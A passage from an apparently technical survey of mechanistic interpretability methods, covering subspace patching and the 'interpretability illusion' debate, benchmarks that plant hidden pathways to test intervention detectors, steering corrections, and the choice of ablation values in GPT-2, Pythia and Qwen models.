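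Automatic tests have difficulty judging whether an unnatural activation undermines a particular claim. Grant and colleagues propose a test that isolates the unnatural part of an altered activation and adds it to many natural activations. If the output hardly changes, the unnatural part is classed as harmless. This can show that later layers ignore it on the activations tested. If later layers respond to it, it is classed as harmful regardless of the claim. Grant and colleagues also warn that the test can miss dormant changes.

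*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses a cruder rule. It flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance (distance scaled by the spread in each direction) from the natural average is greater than 2. It then labels the divergence pernicious if the patch has at least a tenth of the original effect, and harmless otherwise. But the size of an effect can't be used to tell which mechanism produced it. A patch that works through the normal mechanism should have a large effect, so under this rule even slight divergence would make it pernicious. The threshold is also doubtful. For normally distributed vectors of 768 numbers, the typical distance is about √768 ≈ 28, so unless the library rescales the distance, it would flag almost every natural activation.

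### The dispute over subspace patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) began the debate about hidden pathways. It showed that a subspace patch can succeed by combining two directions, neither of which carries information to the output. One, called disconnected, varies with the input but does not affect later computation. The other, called dormant, could change the output but has nearly the same value on all natural inputs.

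Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. h₁ is disconnected from the output, h₂ is dormant because it is always 0, and h₃ carries the signal. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

1. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).
2. Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5.
3. Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

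The difference in h₁ between the two inputs has switched on h₂. Both patched states are unnatural, because h₁ and h₃ are always equal on real inputs. This mismatch is harmless after the patch to h₃, since the output does not depend on h₁. The other patch works only because it gives h₂ a value that it never has on real inputs.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that mention Mary and John, then say that John gave something to someone, but stop before naming the recipient. The model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had found attention heads that detect the position of the repeated name and pass it on to later heads, which copy the other name. The MLP of layer 8 (counting from 0) lies between these heads but seemed to contribute little. They used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and one in the residual stream where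 patching would make the model respond as if the two names were swapped.

| Part patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
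| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. For the MLP, the ignored part is the null space of the matrix that converts 3,072 hidden numbers into 768. This null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. Removing the ignored part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP but little of it in the residual stream, where the ignored part consists of directions that the name-copying heads do not read. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the residual-stream direction is faithful to the model's computation and that the MLP direction is an "interpretability illusion".

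They expect such illusions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a network, because the necessary directions exist whether or not the MLP is involved. They still found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 XL on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They advise patching the residual stream, which no information at that position can bypass, and supporting the result with other tests.

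Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard the cases it describes as discoveries about representations spread over many neurons. Networks generally produce variation in directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction may well have an ignored part. They calculate that even h₃ in the toy network fails the test, because it keeps only 20 per cent of its effect when its ignored part is removed.

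This calculation depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line that the direction spans, which means rescaling it to length 1 first. The output is then 5, so h₃ keeps its whole effect, although according to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss worse. But the supposedly illusory direction also keeps its whole effect, because in a network with a single output, only one direction affects the last step. The test therefore can't distinguish h₃ from the supposedly illusory direction in the toy network, whereas in GPT-2 it gave very different results for the MLP and the residual stream.

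Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the experiments. They read an accuracy of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything in the MLP, since DAS reached about 70 per cent in the residual stream. A large relative fall in the logit difference can also mean little. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the answer stays the same. For the factual prompts, the direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so patching along it could just return the source's answer and might fail on any other pair.

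The last objection does not apply to the sentences about names, where Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and sentence templates. They also argue that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal, so removing nearly half of a logit difference matters even if few answers change. They concede that the MLP might contain two useful signals that normally cancel, which patching the whole MLP could not reveal, but they doubt this is common.

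Both sides agree that the patch changes the output, so there is no illusion if the claim is only that this direction can influence the answer. The table is evidence against the claim that the MLP passes on the names' positions in ordinary runs. Neither paper measured how common the problem is over a broad sample of tasks, so that question remained open.

### Training the alignment to stay close

Grant and colleagues try to reduce divergence while DAS searches for a subspace. For each swap, the simple causal model specifies which values the variables should have afterwards. The researcher finds natural activations with those values and averages them to get a target, h_CL, which the paper calls a counterfactual latent vector. If ĥ is the patched activation, the additional loss is

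½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL).

An auxiliary loss term is small when the patched activation is close to the target and points in the same direction. The researcher multiplies this term by a coefficient and adds it to the usual loss, which is low when the network produces the right output. The network's own weights do not change.

With small weights, this loss reduced divergence in the Boundless DAS experiment without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. A second version applies only to the subspaces of the causal variables. The paper tests it on artificial activations with two informative features and 16 dimensions of noise. Training with the second version alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007 and an accuracy of 0.9988, compared with 0.032 and 0.997 for training on outputs alone.

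The new loss also helped when the researchers trained the alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in accuracy on the new classes, and accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in divergence. However, the runs used different losses, so this correlation does not show that divergence caused the errors.

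The intervention is still a swap within a subspace that is claimed to hold the variable, and only the choice of subspace changes. Training without the loss on outputs makes the test stricter, because accuracy then measures something the search did not optimise. But the targets depend on the hypothesis, which the researcher uses to choose which activations to average. An average may also be unnatural, like the midpoint that the small network failed to classify as A. Grant and colleagues add that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out, and that their loss also suppresses harmless divergence.

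### Projecting a steered activation back

Luo and colleagues correct the activation after the edit. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic samples, on one billion residual stream activations. Its own samples were closer to natural activations than the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions were, with Fréchet distances of 5.93 and 6.91 in the larger Llama model. To correct a steered activation, they:

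1. add the steering vector to the original activation,
2. mix the rescaled result half and half with random noise,
3. remove the noise in 20 steps with the diffusion model, and return the result to its original scale.

They tested this on steering towards positive sentiment, sparse autoencoder features and personality traits. At the same strength of effect, a language model rated the corrected text as more fluent.

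Plain steering gives the site the value M(x) + v, which is a deterministic soft intervention. The correction makes the intervention stochastic, because the value then depends on random noise as well as the prompt. The diffusion model may also add other features that usually accompany v or remove some that belonged to the prompt, so the researcher can't attribute a change in the output to v alone. Even without steering, passing activations through a similar procedure raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the sparse autoencoder. A fair control would apply the same noise and correction without v.

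The diffusion model also processes each token's activation separately and receives only a noised version of the original. It can therefore make a vector typical of the layer as a whole without making it fit the sentence. More fluent text may be enough for steering, but a test of a claim about the mechanism also has to account for the possibility that the corrected activation is still inconsistent with the vectors at other positions.

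### Following a curve instead of a straight line

Other work changes the path between two activations. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For the days of the week, this curve forms a loop. They then moved the activations from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.

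The model's answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line it often jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. The researchers measured how far the model's output probabilities departed from a curve fitted to its unaltered outputs. For weekdays, the total departure was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For questions about ages, it was 5.21 and 13.49. On average over four tasks, following the curve reduced the departure by a factor of 2.8.

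They then worked in reverse, searching for activations that would produce natural outputs along the whole path. The paths they found matched the fitted curve better than the straight line did, with R² values of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

Both methods are hard interventions, although the paper calls them steering, because each replaces the activation with a point chosen without regard to the prompt. The two methods insert essentially the same vector as each other at each end of the path, so the curve adds little to a test of whether the site carries the weekday. It tests a further claim, that the arrangement of the days inside the network shapes how the output changes between them. The network doesn't reach the points between two days by itself, since no question has an answer between Monday and Tuesday.

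*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar distortion when a model's predictions follow a normal distribution. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the distribution much too wide by the time its mean reached 500, while steering along the curve preserved the distribution's shape. *Curveball Steering* (2026) finds that, in artificial activation spaces, non-linear steering has a larger advantage when the natural activations lie on a more curved surface. These methods require the researcher to know the shape of the activations first. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns this shape from unlabelled activations, so the path depends less on the researcher's hypothesis.

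All these methods judge an edit by the altered activation or the final output, so they can miss a hidden pathway between the two. Liu and Chen instead train DAS on GPT-2 with a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers, so that the search avoids subspaces that work only by causing such activity.

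## Can an intervention give the right answer through the wrong mechanism?

Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which a patch can succeed through a unit that no natural input activates. In a real language model, researchers don't know in advance which successful patches work this way, so they can't test a proposed warning sign. Liu and Chen address this by adding their own hidden pathways to trained language models. Because they know which interventions depend on those pathways, they can compare methods for detecting those interventions.

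### Adding a pathway that the test prompts never use

The benchmark has two tasks, subject-verb agreement and gender. The agreement task uses prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the gender task, a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen use GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They keep only pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly with a logit difference of more than 1 in either direction.

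They intervene on the residual stream at the subject or at the last position, and add the hidden pathway to an MLP two or four layers later. Each planted unit computes

a(x) = max(0, u · z(x) − b),

where z(x) is the vector that enters that MLP at the last position, u is a fixed direction and b is a threshold. To set b, they calculate u · z(x) for every benchmark prompt, take the largest value and add between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations. Suppose the largest value is 4, the standard deviation is 1 and the added margin is 0.5. The threshold is then 4.5, so the unit outputs zero on every benchmark prompt. If an intervention raises u · z to 5.5, the unit outputs 1, which changes the logit difference by about 3.

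Each configuration has 24 such units. Half read directions in which natural activations vary a lot, so an intervention can activate them by going too far in a natural direction. The other half read directions in which natural activations hardly vary, like the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described. Some units push the output towards the answer that normally goes with their direction, and others have a random effect.

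The pathways come in four families, which differ in where the units send their output:

- **Silent:** new units write directly to the residual stream.
- **Hijack:** the units drive one existing neuron that has a large effect on the answer.
- **Distributed:** the units drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** the units drive 128 existing neurons, but a limit keeps each neuron between the 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles of its natural values. Only the combination of values is unnatural.

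In all families except in-range, an active pathway takes at least one neuron outside its natural range. The pathways are certain to be inactive on the benchmark prompts, but other text might exceed the threshold and activate them.

### Switching the pathways off

For every intervention, Liu and Chen compare the logit difference with the planted pathways on and off. They call a decision pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of its margin. They call a successful intervention a wrong-mechanism success if the answer changes when the pathways are off. These invented figures illustrate the labels for interventions that should produce a positive logit difference:

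| Pathways on | Pathways off | Pathways' contribution | Pathway-dominated | Wrong-mechanism success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | no | no |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | yes | no |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | yes | yes |

Every wrong-mechanism success is pathway-dominated, but the reverse is not true. Both labels are exact only for the planted pathways. If the original model already has hidden pathways, a success that depends on them still counts as genuine.

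### The interventions

Each configuration includes 1,500 interventions in most runs, from six types:

| Type | What replaces the activation |
|---|---|
| Full patch | The whole vector from the source prompt |
| Mean difference | The base vector plus a random multiple, up to 5, of the difference between the two class averages |
| DAS, trained on the unmodified model | A swap along one trained direction, scaled by a random factor from 0.2 to 4 |
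| Mixed DAS | As above, but with the direction turned by up to 85° towards a random natural direction |
| DAS, trained with the pathways present | A swap along a direction that the search could fit to the pathways |
| Restricted DAS | A swap along a direction trained with the pathways present, but outside the subspace thought to hold the real signal |

These interventions include hard, soft and stochastic ones. A full patch is hard with respect to the site. Adding a mean difference is soft, and drawing its multiple at random makes it stochastic. A scaled swap is less obvious. If the base has the value m along the trained direction and the source has m′, scaling by s gives

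m + s(m′ − m) = (1 − s)m + s m′.

When s = 1, the new value is m′ regardless of the base, so the swap is hard with respect to that direction. For any other s, the new value still depends on the base. For example, if m = 1, m′ = 3 and s = 2, the new value is 5, which is larger than either prompt's value.

In total, Liu and Chen ran 928 configurations with 1,405,500 interventions, including the tests without planted pathways and some additional runs on other hardware.

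### Distance at the patched site

An altered activation that lies far from natural ones is an obvious warning sign. Liu and Chen tested several measures of this distance on successful interventions only, because researchers cite these as evidence. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it is higher for a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than for a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

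Two of the measures are the distance to the nearest natural activation and the local-PCA distance, which is the distance from a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model and for every family of pathway, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on either task.

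Liu and Chen suggest that a small shift can change the model's decision through a planted pathway, while changing it through the normal mechanism often takes a larger shift. Suppose the logit difference starts at −2, and a shift of size s raises it by s through the normal mechanism. A planted pathway becomes active at s = 1 and adds another 3(s − 1). The logit difference then reaches zero at s = 1.25, instead of at s = 2 through the normal mechanism alone.

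1. With the pathway on, the logit difference for s above 1 is −2 + s + 3(s − 1) = 4s − 5, which is positive when s is greater than 1.25.
2. With the pathway off, it is −2 + s, which is positive only when s is greater than 2.
3. Shifts between 1.25 and 2 are therefore wrong-mechanism successes, and shifts above 2 count as genuine.

If distance from natural activations grows with s, every wrong-mechanism success is closer to them than every genuine success, so the AUROC is 0. This result is partly due to how successes are labeled. At s = 2.5, the pathway supplies 4.5 of the logit difference of 5, but the success still counts as genuine because the normal mechanism alone would have given 0.5.

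With the other label, larger distances in the example instead go with greater use of the pathway, because every successful shift is pathway-dominated. When Liu and Chen used this label and included failed interventions, the nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84. A distance can therefore appear useful in a test that includes failures but mislead a researcher who applies it only to successes.

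A separate experiment on a small artificial network measured how often detectors flag harmless changes, meaning those with no effect on later layers. With each detector's threshold set to catch 90 per cent of the interventions that depended on a planted pathway, three detectors that measure distance at the intervention site also flagged 93 to 100 per cent of the harmless changes. Grant and colleagues' test, which adds the unnatural part of an altered activation to natural ones, flagged only 4 per cent.

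### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

Liu and Chen's own measure, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), tests how much of a decision depends on unnatural activity after the patched site. It does not use the labels. The main version works as follows:

1. Run the model on natural prompts for each answer. For every MLP neuron after the site, record the 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles of its values at the last position.
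2. Carry out the intervention, and note the answer and its logit difference, LD.
3. Repeat the intervention, but limit each of these neurons to its recorded range for that answer. Work through the layers in order, so that later layers receive the limited values. Call the new logit difference LD_clamped.
4. Calculate how much of the margin has disappeared, relative to a typical margin on natural prompts:

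HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD on natural prompts|.

Suppose the intervention gives a logit difference of 2, clamping reduces it to −1, and the typical natural margin is 4. HPC is then (2 − (−1))/4 = 0.75. The sign in the formula makes the same calculation work for the other answer.

The clamp is a soft intervention because it changes only values outside the recorded range. A neuron whose value lies within that range still responds to its causes. HPC uses this soft intervention on later neurons to check what another intervention has shown about an earlier site. For a planted silent unit, however, the recorded range contains only zero, so the clamp becomes a hard intervention that switches the unit off. This is almost the same operation that defines the label, so Liu and Chen treat the silent family as a sanity check.

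The table gives the range of average scores for successful interventions over the four models and two tasks.

| Measure | Silent, hijack and distributed | In-range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance at the site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance at the site | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Unusual activity in later layers, without clamping | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
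| HPC with range clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with local projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Measuring unusual activity in later layers is less reliable than HPC because that activity may not affect the answer. A stricter version of HPC clamps only neurons that are almost never active on natural prompts. It detects silent pathways well but scores only 0.51 to 0.77 when a pathway uses neurons that are normally active.

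Some of these scores are less reliable than they appear in the table. They are averages over configurations, and when Liu and Chen ranked the scores within each configuration and then pooled them, HPC with range clamping scored only 0.68 to 0.77 for the same three families on GPT-2's gender task. When they repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the HPC score fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66. HPC's advantage over site distances is more stable for silent, hijack and distributed pathways. For these families on the three larger models, HPC with range clamping beat the local-PCA distance by at least 0.26 in every single-seed average.

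Clamping many neurons at once can also have effects that are hard to predict from clamping them one at a time. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in GPT-2 Small on sentences where the model has to name a recipient. Overwriting all 144 attention heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but overwriting only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7. Liu and Chen warn that when later layers compensate for the clamp, HPC can overestimate how much a decision depends on unnatural activity. An underestimate also seems possible, because a component that makes up for a clamped neuron reduces the measured loss.

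### Pathways hidden in combinations

Range clamping fails on most in-range pathways. It scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models and 0.54 on GPT-2's gender task. It scored high only on GPT-2's agreement task, at 0.94.

Clamping each neuron separately keeps the activation inside a box with sides parallel to the axes. Natural activations fill only part of that box because neurons do not vary independently. An in-range pathway produces an unnatural combination of values inside the box, so the clamp leaves it unchanged.

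To detect such combinations, Liu and Chen added a step before the clamp. For each later layer, they found the 30 closest natural activations with the same answer, fit a flat surface through them and moved the altered activation onto that surface. This raised the in-range scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on the Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. On the gender task, the scores were still only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen. The Qwen score comes from few configurations, because interventions at the subject rarely changed the model's answer.

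HPC also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it can miss pathways through attention heads or other positions. It needs natural runs with the same answer as the intervention, so it is easiest to apply when there are few possible answers.

### Searches for a subspace often find the planted pathway

DAS trains a direction to produce the output that a hypothesis predicts. If an unused pathway produces that output more easily than the normal mechanism does, the search has no reason to avoid it. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways and measured how many of its successes were pathway-dominated:

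| Model | Gender task | Agreement task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On GPT-2's gender task, these searches succeeded on 87 to 91 per cent of trials. This accuracy alone would give a researcher good reason to believe, mistakenly, that the direction carried gender in the model's normal computation. Earlier work had shown that a sufficiently flexible map can align any algorithm with a network, but this misleading result required only a single direction.

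The table uses the weaker label, so in some of these cases the answer might have been the same without the pathways. Liu and Chen also deliberately gave the pathways a strong effect. The percentages therefore show what DAS does when an easy shortcut exists, not how often trained models contain one. The lower figures for GPT-2 on agreement suggest that a strong natural signal can make the search less likely to settle on a shortcut. Fewer successes involved in-range pathways, 6 to 25 per cent on the gender task.

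Even directions that DAS learns on the unmodified model can succeed through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen applied such directions with random scaling to models that had these pathways, and 31 to 77 per cent of successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated. The search could not have fitted the pathways, but a scaled swap can still push the activation far enough to trigger them.

Restricted DAS tests whether the search can succeed without the direction that seems to carry the real signal. Liu and Chen exclude the direction that DAS found in the unmodified model and the 32 principal components (the directions of greatest variation) at the site. If the whole signal lies in the excluded subspace, any success must come from other directions.

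On GPT-2's gender task, restricted DAS still succeeded on 12 to 26 per cent of trials with the same three families, and all of these successes were pathway-dominated. In the Pythia models, it succeeded on 16 to 24 per cent of agreement trials, but only 20 to 51 per cent of those successes were pathway-dominated. We would expect this if part of the agreement signal lies outside the excluded directions. Success under restriction therefore does not prove that a pathway is unnatural.

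### Penalising unnatural activity in later layers

Liu and Chen then added a penalty to DAS training on GPT-2. The penalty grows as later MLP activations get farther from a subspace that holds most of the natural variation for the intended answer.

On the gender task with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, the penalty reduced the success rate from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The share of successes that were pathway-dominated fell from 98.5–100 per cent to 4.5–4.7 per cent. GPT-2 therefore had a natural route to almost the same accuracy, but the ordinary search had not found it.

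The penalty did not solve the problem for restricted DAS. It lowered the success rate on the gender task from 66 to 17 per cent with hijack pathways, but only from 52.5 to 41 per cent with silent pathways. In both cases, every remaining success was still pathway-dominated. The success rate should be low when the search cannot use the natural signal, so a penalty that leaves it at 41 per cent is inadequate.

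These tests also provide little evidence about whether the penalty helps with in-range pathways, because none of the successes in the comparison runs, which used ordinary DAS without the penalty, were pathway-dominated. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2, at a single site, and with one or two random seeds.

### How often does this happen in unmodified models?

Models without planted pathways have no exact labels, so Liu and Chen used HPC with range clamping on them. They counted the successes that scored above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. These made up at most 0.8 per cent of successes for full patches, mean differences, DAS and mixed DAS in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen2.5-7B. The tests included a third task, in which the model names a recipient.

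Restricted DAS makes the search harder by excluding some directions. In Pythia-6.9B, excluding only one principal component and the original DAS direction gave average success rates of 24 to 33 per cent on the three tasks. None of the 2,232 successes had a score above 1. Liu and Chen consider this consistent with a genuine signal that extends beyond a few principal directions, rather than with a hidden pathway.

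The result was different for Qwen2.5-7B. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 restricted-DAS successes had a score above 1 with one principal component excluded, and 47 of 155 did with four excluded. These are about 30 per cent of successes, but restricted DAS succeeded on only 6 per cent of trials. On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 with one component excluded and 8 of 69 with four.

All these cases occurred at the last position after layer 20 and involved normally active neurons that the intervention drove outside their usual range. Clamping removed up to about six natural margins. The altered activations were 2.5 to 7 times as far from the local natural surface as full patches at the same site. This comparison still doesn't show that distance works as a detector, because a full patch inserts a vector that the model produced on a real prompt.

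Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without planted pathways, they cannot confirm that the model never uses the same mechanism naturally. The recorded ranges come from the same templated prompts as the interventions, so a neuron outside its range on these prompts might reach the same value on other text.

### What the check can miss

As a positive control, Liu and Chen used models with planted pathways to apply the same threshold to interventions known to succeed through the wrong mechanism. The threshold detected 80 to 94 per cent of those that used silent, hijack or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used in-range pathways.

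The near-absence of high scores is therefore evidence only about pathways that take individual neurons outside their range. The check caught 0.3 per cent of in-range pathways on the gender task in Pythia-6.9B. If a tenth of the 2,232 restricted-DAS successes in that model used in-range pathways, we would expect about 0.7 high scores at the same detection rate (223 × 0.003), so finding none would not be surprising.

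For the two largest models, the check also covered only every second MLP layer after the site, but always included the layer with the planted pathway when there was one. The positive control may therefore overstate how well the check would detect a natural pathway in an unknown layer.

The results also do not settle the dispute over subspace patching. Makelov and colleagues found their disputed direction inside an MLP and regarded the residual stream as a safer place to patch. Liu and Chen intervened only on the residual stream, so their low rates do not show whether directions inside MLPs have the problem Makelov and colleagues described.

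### Tools that flag patches by distance

The software library *reward-lens* flags altered activations by their Mahalanobis distance from natural ones and does not examine activity in later layers. An intervention that gives the right answer through the wrong mechanism would therefore trigger no warning if the altered activations were close to natural ones, however large its effect.

Liu and Chen's scores for a version of the Mahalanobis distance suggest that interventions could often give the right answer through the wrong mechanism. In Qwen2.5-7B, the scores for silent, hijack and distributed pathways were only 0.28 to 0.38, so a large distance was, if anything, a sign of genuine success. In GPT-2, the scores for these families were 0.65 to 0.82, so a threshold that helps with one model may be misleading with another.

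The library also calculates a reliability score, which is 1 minus the share of patched components that it labels pernicious, and warns when the score is below 0.7. A model with 32 layers has 64 components in this analysis, so the library warns only if it labels at least 20 of them pernicious. If it labels only one pernicious, the score is 0.98, even if the researcher's conclusion depends on that component. The paper that introduces the library describes the check as a partial mitigation.

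Liu and Chen did not test reward models, which score other models' answers, so the library's error rate is unknown. To replace the distance with HPC, the library's users would first have to decide which natural runs count as having the same output, because a reward model produces a number instead of choosing between two answers.

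## Do conclusions hold when the replacement value is drawn from a distribution?

Researchers often test whether a network needs one of its parts by ablating it, which means overwriting its activation with a value that should carry no information about the current prompt. Choosing this value means choosing a distribution. Zero and mean ablation put all the probability on a single vector, while resample ablation spreads it over the vectors that the part produces on other inputs. The same part can look essential or irrelevant depending on the replacement. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value among the choices that papers often leave implicit.

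### What each replacement keeps

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, writes a head's output on input x as μ + δ(x), where μ is the head's average output over a reference set of inputs and δ(x) is the departure from that average. Zero ablation removes both terms, mean ablation removes only δ(x), and resample ablation keeps μ but replaces δ(x) with δ(x′), the departure on another input x′.

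| Replacement | What it keeps | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | What happens if this part adds nothing? | It also removes any constant that later layers rely on |
| Mean | The average | What happens if this part stops varying? | The average may be a vector that no input produces |
| Original value plus Gaussian noise | A blurred copy of the original | How much disturbance does the network tolerate here? | Some information survives, and the network never met such noise in training |
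| Value from a random input | The full range of natural values | Does it matter which input the value came from? | It inserts information about another input |
| Best constant for the task | Whatever constant hurts performance least | How well could the network do without information from this part? | The constant may itself supply part of the answer |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for an activation.

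*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example using Tracr, which compiles a program into the weights of a small transformer, so the correct algorithm is known. One such program outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". An attention head in this model uses one of its connections from the input only to get the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, which makes the connection look necessary.

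An earlier benchmark treated the connections needed under zero ablation as the correct answer when grading three search algorithms that rely on resampling or approximate it. None of the algorithms fully recovered that answer. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work on single connections, then regraded all three against the connections needed under resampling. All three recovered this answer perfectly. Whether the connection belongs in the explanation depends on whether working out positions is part of the task, and choosing an ablation implicitly decides this.

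### Two small examples

Suppose an activation h is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and the output is h², which is always 1. The mean of h is 0, so mean ablation changes the output to 0. Resampling replaces h with +1 or −1, so the output stays at 1.

Mean ablation correctly shows that the output would change if h were 0, but it does not show that the output uses the information h carries about the input. Resampling shows that the output is the same whichever input h came from, which does not mean that later computation ignores h.

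In a second example, h₁ and h₂ both equal s, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The output is h₁ × h₂, so it is again always 1.

- If the researcher draws h₁ from all inputs and leaves h₂ alone, the two match half the time. The output is then 1 or −1 equally often, and its average is 0.
- If the researcher draws h₁ only from inputs with the same s, the two always match and the output is 1.

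The unrestricted draw shows only that the output depends on whether h₁ and h₂ match. The output does not depend on s. If the researcher draws both activations together from one other input, the output stays at 1 whatever that input's s is. As described earlier, pooled draws can also produce an average effect when no single prompt has one.

The restricted draw supports the claim that nothing in h₁ matters apart from s, but only trivially, because in this example h₁ contains nothing else. Every draw returns the value it replaces, so the test could not have failed. A restricted draw is informative only if the activation varies across the inputs that the restriction allows.

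### Separating lost information from wrong information

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can harm performance. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the network either treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of activations that did not occur in training.

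To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the activation with the constant that keeps the network's output closest to the original on average. They find this constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. They also prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage:

1. Let g(a) be the average damage when the activation has the constant value a on every input.
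2. If a researcher instead draws the value at random, without regard to the input, the expected damage is a weighted average of g(a) over the values drawn.
3. A weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest term, which is the damage done by the best constant.

For the two examples above, the average squared difference from the original output of 1 is:

| Replacement for h or h₁ | Output h² | Output h₁ × h₂ |
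|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean | 1 | 1 |
| Value from a random input | 0 | 2 |
| Normal distribution with the same mean and variance | 2 | 2 |
| Best constant | 0 | 1 |

In the first example, the best constant is 1 or −1, and either does no damage. In the second, the best constant is 0. Resampling does twice as much damage there as the constant does, because an output of −1 is further from 1 than 0 is. On Li and Janson's account, half of the damage from resampling comes from deletion and half from spoofing. If the replacement is drawn from the normal distribution, h² still averages 1 in the first example, but a single output can be any value from 0 upwards.

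Li and Janson tested the method on indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 Small must name the recipient of a gift. For the median attention head or MLP, the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. They infer that spoofing causes most of the damage in the older methods.

The ranking of components by importance changed less than the size of their effects. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced the names in each prompt with random ones and inserted the resulting activations. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for the best constant. An activation from a similar prompt may still carry information that helps with the task, so the reference is not a ground truth.

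Replacing a part's activation with the best constant can understate what the part contributes in ordinary runs. If most prompts in a task have the same answer, the constant could score well by pushing the network towards that answer. It could also lie far from any natural activation and work through a hidden pathway. The measure therefore gives the smallest possible loss in performance without information from the part.

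### Causal scrubbing

Resampling can also test a whole hypothesis about a network at once. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is the most complete test of this kind. The researcher represents the network as a graph of computations, proposes a simpler graph to explain it, and states which nodes correspond. Two inputs are interchangeable at a node if the simpler graph computes the same value there for both. The algorithm then makes as many of the permitted replacements as it can in a single run.

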